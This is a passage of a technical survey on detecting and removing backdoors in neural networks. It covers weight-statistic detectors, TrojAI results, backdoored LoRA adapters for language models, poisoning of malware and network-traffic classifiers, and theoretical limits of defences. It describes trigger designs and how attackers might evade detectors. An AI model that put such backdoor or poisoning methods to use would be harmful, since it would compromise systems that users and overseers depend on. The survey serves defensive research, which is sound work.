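Weight analysis assumes that training a backdoor into a model leaves statistical traces in its weights. To look for these traces, a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed many statistics for each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer. These include the smallest, largest, mean and median weight, the spread and skew of the weights, several norms (measures of overall size), and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The team then used labelled clean and backdoored models to train standard classifiers, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), to recognise combinations of these statistics that suggest a backdoor.

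A simplified example has two models, each with a single layer of two neurons:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest weight is 4 in both. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is 5 in both. But the singular values are 4 and 3 for $W_1$, and 5 and 0 for $W_2$, which responds to its input in one direction only. The stable rank $r$ captures this difference by comparing the Frobenius norm with the largest singular value:

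$$r(W) = \frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{\sigma_{\max}(W)^2}, \qquad r(W_1) = \frac{25}{16} \approx 1.56, \qquad r(W_2) = \frac{25}{25} = 1$$

Suppose that the backdoored reference models tend to have a low stable rank, because the backdoor added one strong direction. A logistic regression trained on those models might then estimate the probability of a backdoor as:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10.4 - 8r)}}$$

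This gives 0.11 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. The detector uses no pictures, sentences or recordings, and it doesn't depend on which of these the models take. However, the numbers 10.4 and 8 came from the reference models, so the detector would flag clean models of another design if their stable rank were normally near 1.

Detectors need many statistics because single ones are usually weak. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) compares the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored image classifiers from the September 2022 round. The two groups overlapped so much that a detector based on the average did no better than guessing, but a random forest found a reliable signal in the separate norms of all the layers.

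One early method can work without reference models. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) treats a backdoor as an outlier among the weights. As Reese and colleagues explain the idea, a trigger that works on any input forces the final layer to accept a much wider range of features for the target class than for the others. In most common networks those features are never negative, so the target class ends up with unusually large weights. The defender adds up each class's weights, sorts the sums from the largest $s_1$ to the smallest $s_K$, and computes:

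$$Q = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 - s_K}$$

For sums of 3.4, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, $Q$ is 2.2/2.5, or 0.88, so the first class is a clear outlier. On a varied set of more than 650 models, the method caught 98% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged under 4% of the clean ones. But with only two classes $Q$ is always 1, so this is another outlier test that cannot work on a two-class sentiment classifier. The reasoning also applies less well to a trigger that affects only one source class. Reference models still help in choosing the threshold, because the normal variation in the sums differs between architectures and datasets.

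### The linear method and the order of neurons

The linear method skips the statistics and uses the weights themselves. It flattens all of a model's weights into one long list $x$ and trains a logistic regression to separate clean from backdoored models:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v^\top x + b)}}$$

Here $v$ has one coefficient for each weight. The method first rescales each weight array and subtracts the weights of a reference model, which leaves mostly the change made by further training. Because a model can have millions of weights while the defender has a few hundred models, the method then keeps only the 25 arrays that best separate the two groups, and within them the 1,000 best individual weights.

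This can only work if the weight at a given place in the list does a similar job in every model. That is roughly true when all the models started from the same pre-trained network, but not when they started from different random weights, because their neurons end up in different orders. TSC exploits this same freedom to reorder neurons.

Sorting the values in each array removes the problem but discards the position of every weight. The table shows how sorting affected AUC. The first four rows are from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition whose models started from random weights. The others are from TrojAI's September 2022 round, by which time the programme's models typically started from pre-trained weights.

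| Models | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Road signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting greatly improved detection when the order was arbitrary and worsened it when the order was meaningful. How much it worsened detection is uncertain, because Reese and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.99 for the sorted version over the whole of the same TrojAI round.

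Most of ICSI's statistics avoid the issue. Swapping the two neurons in the example swaps the rows of $W_2$, which leaves its norm, singular values and stable rank as they were. A team at SRI went further and designed a neural network that cannot respond to the order at all. They wrote a general function of the weights as a series and worked out which coefficients must be equal if reordering is to make no difference. For three numbers, up to squared terms, 13 coefficients reduce to 4:

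$$f(x) = k_0 + k_1 s + k_2 s^2 + k_3 q, \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \quad q = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$$

Neither $s$ nor $q$ changes when the three numbers swap places.

SRI extended the same reasoning to the rows and columns of a matrix to build a network that can learn its own statistics from raw weights. On the PDF malware models, it reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for a version that used histograms of the weights and singular values. It used so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so SRI tried it only on the small PDF models.

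### Results by domain

The table gives the AUC of the three approaches in each round where Reese and colleagues list a result. The last column gives their best result for any other detector they compare with the linear method. SRI's figures are for histograms, except on PDF malware.

| Round | Task | ICSI statistics | Linear method | SRI network | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2022 | Three text tasks | – | – | 0.77 | – |
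| Aug 2022 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Sep 2022 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Dec 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Feb 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | – | 0.93 |
| Jul 2023 | Agents, fixed lava | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Aug 2023 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – | 0.99 |
| Aug 2023 | Agents, random lava | 0.95 | 0.89 | – | 1.00 |
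| Nov 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| Feb 2024 | Network traffic | 0.72 | – | – | – |

Weight analysis did well on text, agents and two kinds of malware, so it is not limited to images. Its worst result was on images, where the linear method's AUC fell from 0.96 in one object-detection round to 0.52, barely better than guessing, in the next. Both rounds used the same input format, but the earlier one used two architectures and a single dataset, while the later one used several datasets and a wider choice of architectures.

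NIST found the same drop for detectors of every type. It counted a detector as good if its cross-entropy was below 0.5 and its AUC was at least 0.85. In August 2022, 70 detectors from ten teams passed. In February 2023 only ten did, all from the team that included Purdue, whose main method was trigger inversion. The triggers were also more varied in the later round, so the variety of models may not fully explain the drop.

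Architecture also affected accuracy within rounds. In September 2022, ICSI's better detectors correctly judged 88% of ResNet-50 models but only 77% of MobileNets. The number of classes had a similar effect. Across all the good detectors of that round, accuracy was 87% on models with more than 15 classes and 76% on models with fewer, a group that would include a carmaker's three-class sign classifier.

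### Reference models, and why size matters

A defender without clean samples can still use weight analysis, but needs a collection of clean and backdoored models similar to the suspect model. TrojAI supplied such a collection, but the carmaker would have to train its own. NIST's image classifiers each took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The September 2022 training set had 288 models, so a collection of that size would take 1,440 to 2,880 hours on one card. Checking a suspect model afterwards is very quick.

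Fewer models may be enough in simple cases. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the sorted linear method reached an AUC above 0.95 with 20 reference models. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 even when the reference and test models had different triggers. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess the trigger correctly, at least when the models otherwise match.

Backdoors are harder to detect in large models. A backdoor in a small network requires big changes to a few weights, whereas in a large one it can consist of many slight changes that resemble ordinary variation. Detection is also harder when a network has far more capacity than its normal task needs, because many weights could change without affecting its accuracy. ICSI found that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. But the comparison mixed different architectures, and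 larger models also produce more statistics, so a classifier needs more reference models to avoid being misled by chance patterns.

The number of reference models fell as the models grew. NIST released 1,000 labelled image classifiers in June 2020 and 12 language models in April 2024. Reese and colleagues' tables of weight-analysis results include no language-model round, and trigger inversion became the more successful approach in the later phases. Reese and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models, but a shortage of reference models would have had much the same effect.

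Results from 2026 suggest that the lack of a suitable comparison may matter more than size. They concern LoRA adapters, small updates that people download to adapt a language model to a task. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

The defender can inspect $\Delta W$ directly, without the much larger $W$ hiding it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computed five statistics from the singular values of $\Delta W$ for each of four types of attention matrix. A logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified every unseen adapter for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The adapters covered reasoning, code and several other kinds of task.

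*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result with even simpler statistics. On adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, norms of $\Delta W$ over the 196 modified matrices perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones.

Detection was perfect even though these models are much larger than an ordinary image classifier. This agrees with TrojAI's experience that backdoors are easier to find when every model is a fine-tuned copy of the same original. The result is less encouraging for a buyer who receives a complete model and has no trusted original to subtract from it. The researchers also made the backdoored adapters themselves, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep the norms and singular values of the update within the normal range.

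Even when weight analysis correctly detects a backdoor, it gives the defender little to act on. It produces only a probability, and doesn't show what activates the backdoor or what the backdoor does. Trigger inversion, by contrast, can produce a trigger that the carmaker could show to the contractor.

### Moving between domains

One of the programme's main findings was that "Cross-Domain Generalization Is Limited", although weight analysis seems well suited to any input format, since the same code can compute a norm in a speech recogniser or a malware detector. Reese and colleagues write that a technique that works for image recognition often fails for language, because both the data and the model structure differ.

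NIST wanted to measure how specialised the detectors were, but it could not run every detector on every round, because the teams had built each one for a particular task and type of input. It therefore swapped detectors only among three early image-classification rounds, and many transferred badly even there. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were meant for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors became more general with each round. Its last ones did well on two of the rounds and moderately well on the third, probably because the team had by then seen more kinds of model.

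The teams changed different things between domains. ICSI chose which statistics to extract. For the February 2023 object detectors, it extracted so many that checking all the models took 34 hours, compared with under an hour in every other round. SRI used histograms for most rounds and raw weights for the PDF models. On the February 2023 object detectors, it got an AUC of only 0.51 from how the weights responded to triggered inputs, and 0.76 from which classes the models confused on those inputs.

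For the agents, SRI also built a detector that measures how small changes in an agent's observations affect its choice of action. It reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first lava round and 0.98 in the second without any tuning, so it transferred well within one domain. For text, SRI built a single detector for three tasks by converting their outputs to a common form. All of these alternatives require running the model on inputs, so they lose the main advantage of weight analysis.

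By the definitions used here, ICSI's basic recipe is close to format-agnostic. Given reference models, the same steps for computing the statistics and training the classifier work for any format. The resulting detector is specific to one kind of model and must be retrained for each new kind. The linear method is more restricted because models with different architectures have weight lists of different lengths.

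None of the 27 datasets contains audio or speech models. Nothing in the recipe rules them out, but someone would first have to train a collection of clean and backdoored speech models. The two object-detection rounds suggest that good results on other kinds of model may not carry over.

### The mitigation rounds

In 2024 the programme also tested whether teams could repair models, with one round on image classifiers and one on language models. NIST scored each repair by its fidelity:

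$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

This fidelity measure differs from the one Zhu and colleagues used for SEAM. If a repair lowers ASR from 100% to 20% and ACC from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on lost accuracy. For language models, NIST replaced ACC with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

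The image round went fairly well. SRI's best method left an attack success rate of 7% and an accuracy of 96% on backdoored models. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. The method compares the model's internal activations on each input with those on 300 clean reference images and corrects the input's activations if necessary, leaving the backdoor in the weights. A simple form of weight pruning achieved a fidelity of 0.52 and reduced accuracy on clean models to 51%.

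SRI's method also depends on the format of the models it learned from, a set of 288 street-sign classifiers. In a separate test, replacing the reference images with images from another source raised ASR from 17.8% to 29.0%.

The language-model round went badly. These are five of the seven entries on the leaderboard in late December 2024:

| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
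|---|---|---|---|
| Leading entry | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| SRI | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example code | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| SRI with Stony Brook University | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

The leading entry left the backdoors working about two-thirds of the time. The last two entries reduced the models' scores to roughly what guessing would give on four-option questions. Even a fidelity of 0.52 is not far above the 0.43 that a team would have averaged by returning every model unchanged. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, and an unchanged model would have scored 1 if it was clean and 0 if it was not.

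Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. NIST could measure how much of a backdoor remained after a repair because it had planted the triggers itself. A carmaker that repaired its traffic-sign classifier could not make the same measurement, because it would not have the trigger.

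## Network traffic and malware classifiers

A company's security team may run one classifier on network traffic, another on Windows programs and a third on Android apps, so a defence that works on all of them would be useful. These classifiers take tables in which each row describes a file or a group of connections by counts, flags and byte statistics. In the TrojAI rounds, weight analysis was nearly perfect on PDF malware but had an AUC of only 0.72 on network traffic. Researchers have also built defences specifically for security data.

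### What blending does to a flow record

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) uses traffic records that each summarise 30 seconds of connections for one internal computer and one destination port. The table shows two made-up records with a few features of this kind, and an equal blend of the two.

| Feature | Web traffic | Name lookup | Blend |
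|---|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 443 | 53 | 248 |
| TCP connections | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| UDP connections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smallest payload (bytes) | 400 | 60 | 230 |
| Largest payload (bytes) | 5,000 | 60 | 2,530 |
| Total payload (bytes) | 7,000 | 60 | 3,530 |

STRIP blends pairs of inputs, and blending two traffic records can produce an impossible one, such as a record with one and a half TCP connections. A classifier would still return a prediction for it, but its training data contained nothing similar, so the entropy that STRIP measures would be weak evidence of a backdoor. Blending can also destroy the trigger. If the trigger is a value of exactly 66 in one column, averaging it with an ordinary 64 gives 65.

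A patch doesn't make sense for this data either, because the order of the columns is arbitrary and neighbouring columns need not be related. A patch might raise the smallest payload to 6,000 bytes and leave the largest at 5,000, which is impossible. Even a plausible change to one column can require changes to others. For example, if the smallest payload across three connections is 400 bytes and the largest is 5,000, the total must be between 5,800 and 10,400.

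Programs are even harder to alter, because they have to keep working. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *PBP* that there is no simple way to turn features back into a program, so an altered row of features may not match any program. The same constraints also make attacks harder.

Many security classifiers are not neural networks. Gradient boosting, for example, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a series of tests such as whether a file contains more than five web addresses. It has no neurons to prune and no gradient to guide a trigger search, but it can still learn a backdoor. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) poisoned 2% of the training data in five general-purpose tables, including one of credit-card transactions. The attack's ASR on XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, was at least 95% on every table.

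Tajalli and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to neural networks for tables, and it detected none of their backdoors. Four of the five tables have only two classes, where the anomaly index is always about 0.67, so the method could not have worked on them. Eleven of the twelve scores for backdoored models on those tables are between 0.66 and 0.68. The remaining table has seven classes, so Neural Cleanse could have worked there, but it missed the backdoor in all three models. Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate above 60% in seven of ten models.

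### Clustering the samples that an attacker may have poisoned

Security companies often collect training files from shared repositories, where an attacker can upload files but cannot choose their labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a trigger, and the company correctly labels them benign. A classifier trained on these files may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a benign program, and the attacker then adds the trigger to malware to help it evade detection.

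Severi and colleagues' defence of the training set relies on the attacker being unable to control labels. If the attacker can poison only benign samples, the defender can trust the malicious ones and needs no separate set of clean samples.

The defence first chooses a few important features, because attackers usually need such features to make a trigger effective. It fits a decision tree to the data and ranks features by how much they reduce the entropy of the labels (STRIP also uses entropy, but measures it on predictions). If half the samples are malicious, the entropy is 1 bit. A feature that splits them into two equal groups, one 90% malicious and the other 10%, lowers the average entropy to 0.47 bits. Severi and colleagues kept the top 4 of 1,152 features for traffic and the top 16 of 2,351 for Windows files.

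Next, the OPTICS algorithm groups the benign samples by density in this smaller space. It grows clusters from crowded regions, so the defender does not have to set the number of clusters in advance. Poisoned samples share the trigger's values, so they should be close together in this space even if they differ in the other thousand or more features.

The defender still has to find out which clusters are poisoned. The largest usually contains at least half the samples, and attackers try to poison as few as possible, so the defence assumes that the largest cluster is clean. It trains a model on that cluster and all the malicious samples, then computes the average loss on each remaining cluster $C_j$:

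$$\bar{\ell}(C_j) = -\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{x\in C_j}\log\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to $x$ being malicious. A benign sample adds about 0.05 to the sum if $p(x)$ is 0.05, and 2.30 if it is 0.9. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, retrains the model, and starts scoring again. With 700 clusters, each round adds 35, and 16 rounds add 80% of the clusters. Poisoned clusters should be added last, because the model has not trained on benign samples that contain the trigger. In one traffic experiment, the loss on the poisoned cluster barely improved until the model trained on that cluster.

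The defender can then discard the last 20% of clusters, or keep their samples but overwrite the important features with values from trusted samples. The table gives the range of results at different poisoning rates. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious samples that the model catches. ASR excludes samples that a clean model would have missed anyway.

| Data (gradient boosting) | Last 20% of clusters | ASR before | ASR after | F1 | False alarms on benign samples |
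|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | Discarded | 51–88% | 0–6% | 86–97% | 0.02–0.21% |
| Botnet traffic | Overwritten | 51–88% | 0–11% | 91–95% | 0–0.08% |
| Windows files | Discarded | 25–99% | 6–21% | 98% | 2.0–2.1% |
| Windows files | Overwritten | 25–59% | 25–68% | 98% | 1.6–1.7% |

Discarding clusters worked fairly well on both kinds of data, but overwriting them failed on Windows files. Severi and colleagues also tried a more selective rule, which treats only clusters whose loss changes abnormally once the model has trained on them. When they discarded those clusters, ASR on Windows files fell to 6–7% for the same attacks. On traffic, the same rule raised F1 to about 97% but left ASR at 30–53% at all but the lowest poisoning rate. A team would therefore have to choose the final step separately for each kind of data, probably by planting test backdoors.

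Discarding a fifth of the clusters removes less than a fifth of the samples, because the largest cluster contains so many. If the discarded clusters were of average size, they would contain at most about a tenth of the samples. But the discarded clusters tend to be the unusual ones, so the model learns less about rare kinds of harmless traffic.

Discarding harmed neural networks much more than gradient boosting. On the same traffic data, their F1 after discarding was only 46–65%, and they raised 8,300 to 16,200 false alarms per million benign records, compared with 200 to 2,100 for gradient boosting. Between 11% and 32% of the poisoned samples also stayed in the training set. The procedure runs on either type of model, but few security teams could use the resulting neural network.

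Defences that need clean samples are hard to apply here, because experts have to examine security data before anyone can trust it. Severi and colleagues adapted SEAM, which makes a model forget both its normal task and the backdoor and then relearn the normal task, to their network traffic model. With clean samples equal to 5% of the training set, it reduced the attack success rate only from about 65% to 30%. SEAM had worked well on TrojAI's image and text models with about 0.1%.

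Clustering is less effective when the trigger resembles ordinary data. Severi and colleagues tested a trigger that imitates the normal relationships between traffic features, and 31–65% of those poisoned samples stayed in the gradient-boosting training set. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only their values. Density-based clustering caught 64–77% of the poisoned samples when the attacker chose values with either of the two older methods used in the table above. It caught only 27–44% with two newer methods, which still had an ASR of 79–99% without a defence. Utomo and colleagues did not test the iterative scoring, and they altered rows of features rather than working programs.

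The clustering and scoring could work on other tabular data, provided the defender knows which class might contain poison. By the definitions used here, the defence is format-agnostic between traffic and files, since only its settings change. But it relies on experts to design the features and on knowledge of how security companies label data. A carmaker would not know which class of road sign to suspect, and ranking single pixels would not help if the trigger were a sticker that could appear anywhere. The defence also needs the training set, so someone who buys a finished model cannot use it.

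### Repairing a finished malware classifier

PBP, the method that Nguyen and colleagues presented at the NDSS conference in 2025, is for buyers of finished neural networks. It uses the means $\hat\mu_l$ and variances $\hat\sigma_l^2$ that batch-normalisation layers store during training. Those figures reflect poisoned samples as well as clean ones. PBP trains a new network on clean samples and pushes its own layer statistics $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ towards the stored ones:

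$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\sum_l\Big(\lVert \mu_l-\hat\mu_l\rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2-\hat\sigma_l^2\rVert_2\Big)$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. PBP flags the neurons with the largest gradients during this training as suspect. It then adds random noise to the original model's weights and fine-tunes that model, reversing the updates to the suspect neurons in every other round.

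With clean samples equal to 10% of the training set, PBP reduced the attack success rate on Windows files from about 99% to 15–18%, while five other forms of fine-tuning left it at 99% or more. On Android apps, the attack success rate after PBP was 1–13%. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 points on Windows files and 1.8 on Android apps, mostly because of extra false alarms.

In the Windows experiment, nearly 90% of the triggered malware also fooled a clean model, because the attacker had chosen feature values that already looked benign. Much of what PBP corrected was therefore probably an ordinary weakness of the classifier rather than the backdoor. PBP could run on other networks with batch normalisation, but not on decision trees.

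### Following active paths through an intrusion detector

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, look for the feature that a backdoor uses. Their method relies on a property of networks whose neurons compute $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0,z)$. For any single input, each neuron is either off or passes its value on unchanged, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

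$$h(x) = 3\,\text{relu}(x_1-x_2) - 2\,\text{relu}(x_2-x_1)$$

For the input $(4,1)$ only the first neuron is active, and the formula becomes $3x_1-3x_2$. The first feature contributes 12 and the second −3, for a total of 9. For $(1,2)$ only the second neuron is active, the formula becomes $2x_1-2x_2$, and the contributions are 2 and −4. In general, feature $j$ of input $i$ contributes

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

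where $\beta_{ij}$ is the slope for that feature in the formula for that input. An active path is a chain of weights that leads from a feature through active neurons to the output.

For every record that the detector classifies as benign, the defender computes how much each feature contributed to that classification. The defender then compresses these contributions to fewer dimensions and clusters them by density. The largest cluster represents normal behaviour. The method lists the features whose average contributions differ most between that cluster and the others, and an analyst judges whether the differences are suspicious.

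If it is, the method counts which paths each cluster uses more than 50 times. It zeroes the weights that connect the suspicious feature to the first hidden layer along the backdoor's paths. This needs no retraining.

Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on about 1.9 million network flows from simulated attacks on a small company. The detector had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger used time to live (TTL), a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through and that an attacker can easily set. The highest TTL in a normal flow was between 62 and 64. The researchers set the TTL to 66 as the trigger in 1% of the flows and relabelled the malicious flows among them as benign.

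The contributions formed two clusters, and maximum TTL was the feature that differed most between them. It was 66 in all 3,233 flows in the smaller cluster and in three of the 38,642 flows in the larger one. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the minimum TTL to 61. The table shows the share of malicious flows that the detector caught.

| Trigger | No trigger present: before removal | No trigger present: after | Trigger present: before removal | Trigger present: after |
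|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum TTL of 66 | 91.34% | 90.91% | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| Maximum of 66, minimum of 61 | 90.91% | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.48% |

Removal restored detection almost completely. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of the danger, because it was still 97.79% when the single-feature trigger hid about 95% of attacks. The published percentages are consistent with a test on about 10,000 flows, 231 of them malicious, so one malicious flow changes the detection rate by 0.43 points.

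These triggers were easy to find. No normal flow in the simulation had a maximum TTL of 66, so listing the values in each column would also have revealed this trigger. The two-feature trigger was harder to isolate, as 430 of the 3,573 flows containing it ended up in the normal cluster. Høyheim and colleagues planted both backdoors themselves and did not compare their method with others.

The contribution calculation would work on any network of this type, whatever its input, and Høyheim and colleagues expect it could extend to convolutional networks. It does not apply to decision trees or to BERT, whose neurons use a smooth function. The analyst's part is harder to transfer, because a network specialist knows that TTL should not decide whether traffic is an attack, but nobody has a similar expectation about one pixel or one sample of a sound wave. The method also needs data that contains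 the trigger, and it cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless quirk the model learned by overfitting.

### The value to a security team

A team with several classifiers would gain most from the parts of these defences that do not depend on particular features. It could maintain one program for clustering and scoring, and use it on both traffic and files without guessing what the trigger is. A similar step works on time series. *TrojanTime* (2025) describes a defence that isolates the 5% of samples with the strongest responses in a network's later layers, then makes the network unlearn them. The isolation step does not depend on the data being a time series, but the 5% figure suited an attack that had poisoned 10% of the data, and a real defender would not know the poisoning rate.

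The team would still have to supply the features, a source of trustworthy labels or clean samples, and the settings for each classifier. It would also have to decide how many false alarms its analysts can handle. If a classifier checks millions of harmless records a day, a defence that adds one percentage point of false alarms may do more harm than the backdoor risk it removes.

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model for tables, need protection that weight-based tools cannot provide. These pre-trained networks receive labelled example rows along with the row they have to classify. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the attacker plants the link between trigger and label in those example rows, so the model's weights contain no backdoor. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that operators control who can change the example rows,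 check the rows for poison, and record which rows each prediction relied on. A check for duplicates would catch an exact copy of the target row with the wrong label, but not a row that resembles it.

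## What theory says a defence must assume

The method Høyheim and colleagues built for network traffic can show that a classifier relies on an odd value of one feature, but a specialist still needs knowledge from outside the data to judge whether that reliance is justified. An ideal defence for every input format would need no such knowledge, and several groups have asked how much of it a defender can do without.

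### When a trigger is also a real feature

Suppose a carmaker has 10,000 photographs of road signs, and the only signs with a small blue sticker are 100 correctly labelled stop signs. The road authority may put blue inspection stickers on some stop signs but no other signs, so the sticker really predicts the class. Or an attacker may have added the stickers so that a model trained on the photographs would classify any sign with a sticker as a stop sign. The files could be identical in both cases.

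A detector that sees only the photographs and labels has to behave the same way in both. If it raises an alarm with probability $q$, that is its false-alarm rate when the stickers are genuine, and $1-q$ is its miss rate when they are an attack:

$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}] + \Pr[\text{miss}] = q + (1-q) = 1$$

Tossing a coin does equally well. A better algorithm would not help, but a telephone call to the road authority would.

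Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make this argument with examples rather than a formal proof. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag it. Models trained on untampered data can behave the same way. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer".

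Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on some assumption about the data or the attack, whether or not its developers state it. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and activation clustering assumes that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's activations. Some defences assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows what a defence assumes can try to violate that assumption.

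The stickers would be easier to judge if the attacker had put them on speed-limit signs and labelled those signs "stop", because anyone can see that the labels are wrong. But recognising the error also requires outside knowledge, and people have much less of that for a row of traffic statistics than for a photograph.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues chose an assumption that an attacker cannot easily violate without weakening the attack. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as having a sticker. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The output here is a margin, which is higher when the model is more confident in the example's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

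$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the margin rises from −4 with no stickered examples to 6 with 100 of them, the average strength is 0.1. A working backdoor has to raise the margin from low to high, so its strength must be large for some $k$. The defender assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other equally common feature at the $k$ they look at.

To estimate strength without knowing the feature, the defender trains many models on random subsets of the data. For each example, the defender fits a linear formula that uses the presence or absence of every other example in the training subset to predict the model's output on that example. Poisoned examples have large positive weights in one another's formulas, because each makes the model more confident in the attacker's label for the rest. The defender looks for groups of examples with large mutual weights. An exact search is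 impractical, so the defender uses a greedy search that swaps examples in and out of a group, with 1,000 random starts for each group size. The defender then removes the examples that end up in these groups most often, usually 10% of the data, and retrains.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of them and includes ISPL, a defence that assumes poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. The middle columns show the share of triggered pictures that the model classifies correctly, so higher is better.

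| Attack and share poisoned | Triggered: no defence | Triggered: ISPL | Triggered: strongest feature | Clean: no defence | Clean: strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% | 87.1% | 84.9% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% | 86.9% | 84.8% |

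The new method worked against all eight attacks, with 83.1% to 85.1% accuracy on triggered pictures. ISPL did slightly better on six of the attacks but much worse on the last one in the table.

The assumption failed once, in another attack that poisoned 5% of the data. A random half of the training set held so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths barely separated poisoned from clean examples, with an AUC of 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised the AUC to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by plotting the strength of a backdoor they had planted themselves, which a real defender could not do.

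The procedure does not refer to pixels, so it should run unchanged on any classifier whose labelled training data the defender has. But each experiment required training 100,000 models. The method also assumes that the strongest feature in the data is the backdoor, so it would flag the road authority's genuine stickers if they were the strongest feature.

### Natural Trojans in clean models

A natural Trojan is a weakness that a clean model learned by itself and that an attacker could use like a trigger. TrojAI's test teams suspected that such weaknesses caused some of the programme's false alarms. Reese and colleagues describe three attempts to study them.

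The testers examined clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 126 of the 1,730 clean test models (7%) in the first 12 rounds, with a share of between 1% and 14% in each round. The testers compared the training settings of these models with those of randomly chosen groups of clean models. In some rounds, the misjudged models had received stronger adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the model. In one text round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. No pattern held in every round, and the testers did not establish that any of these models had a weakness an attacker could exploit.

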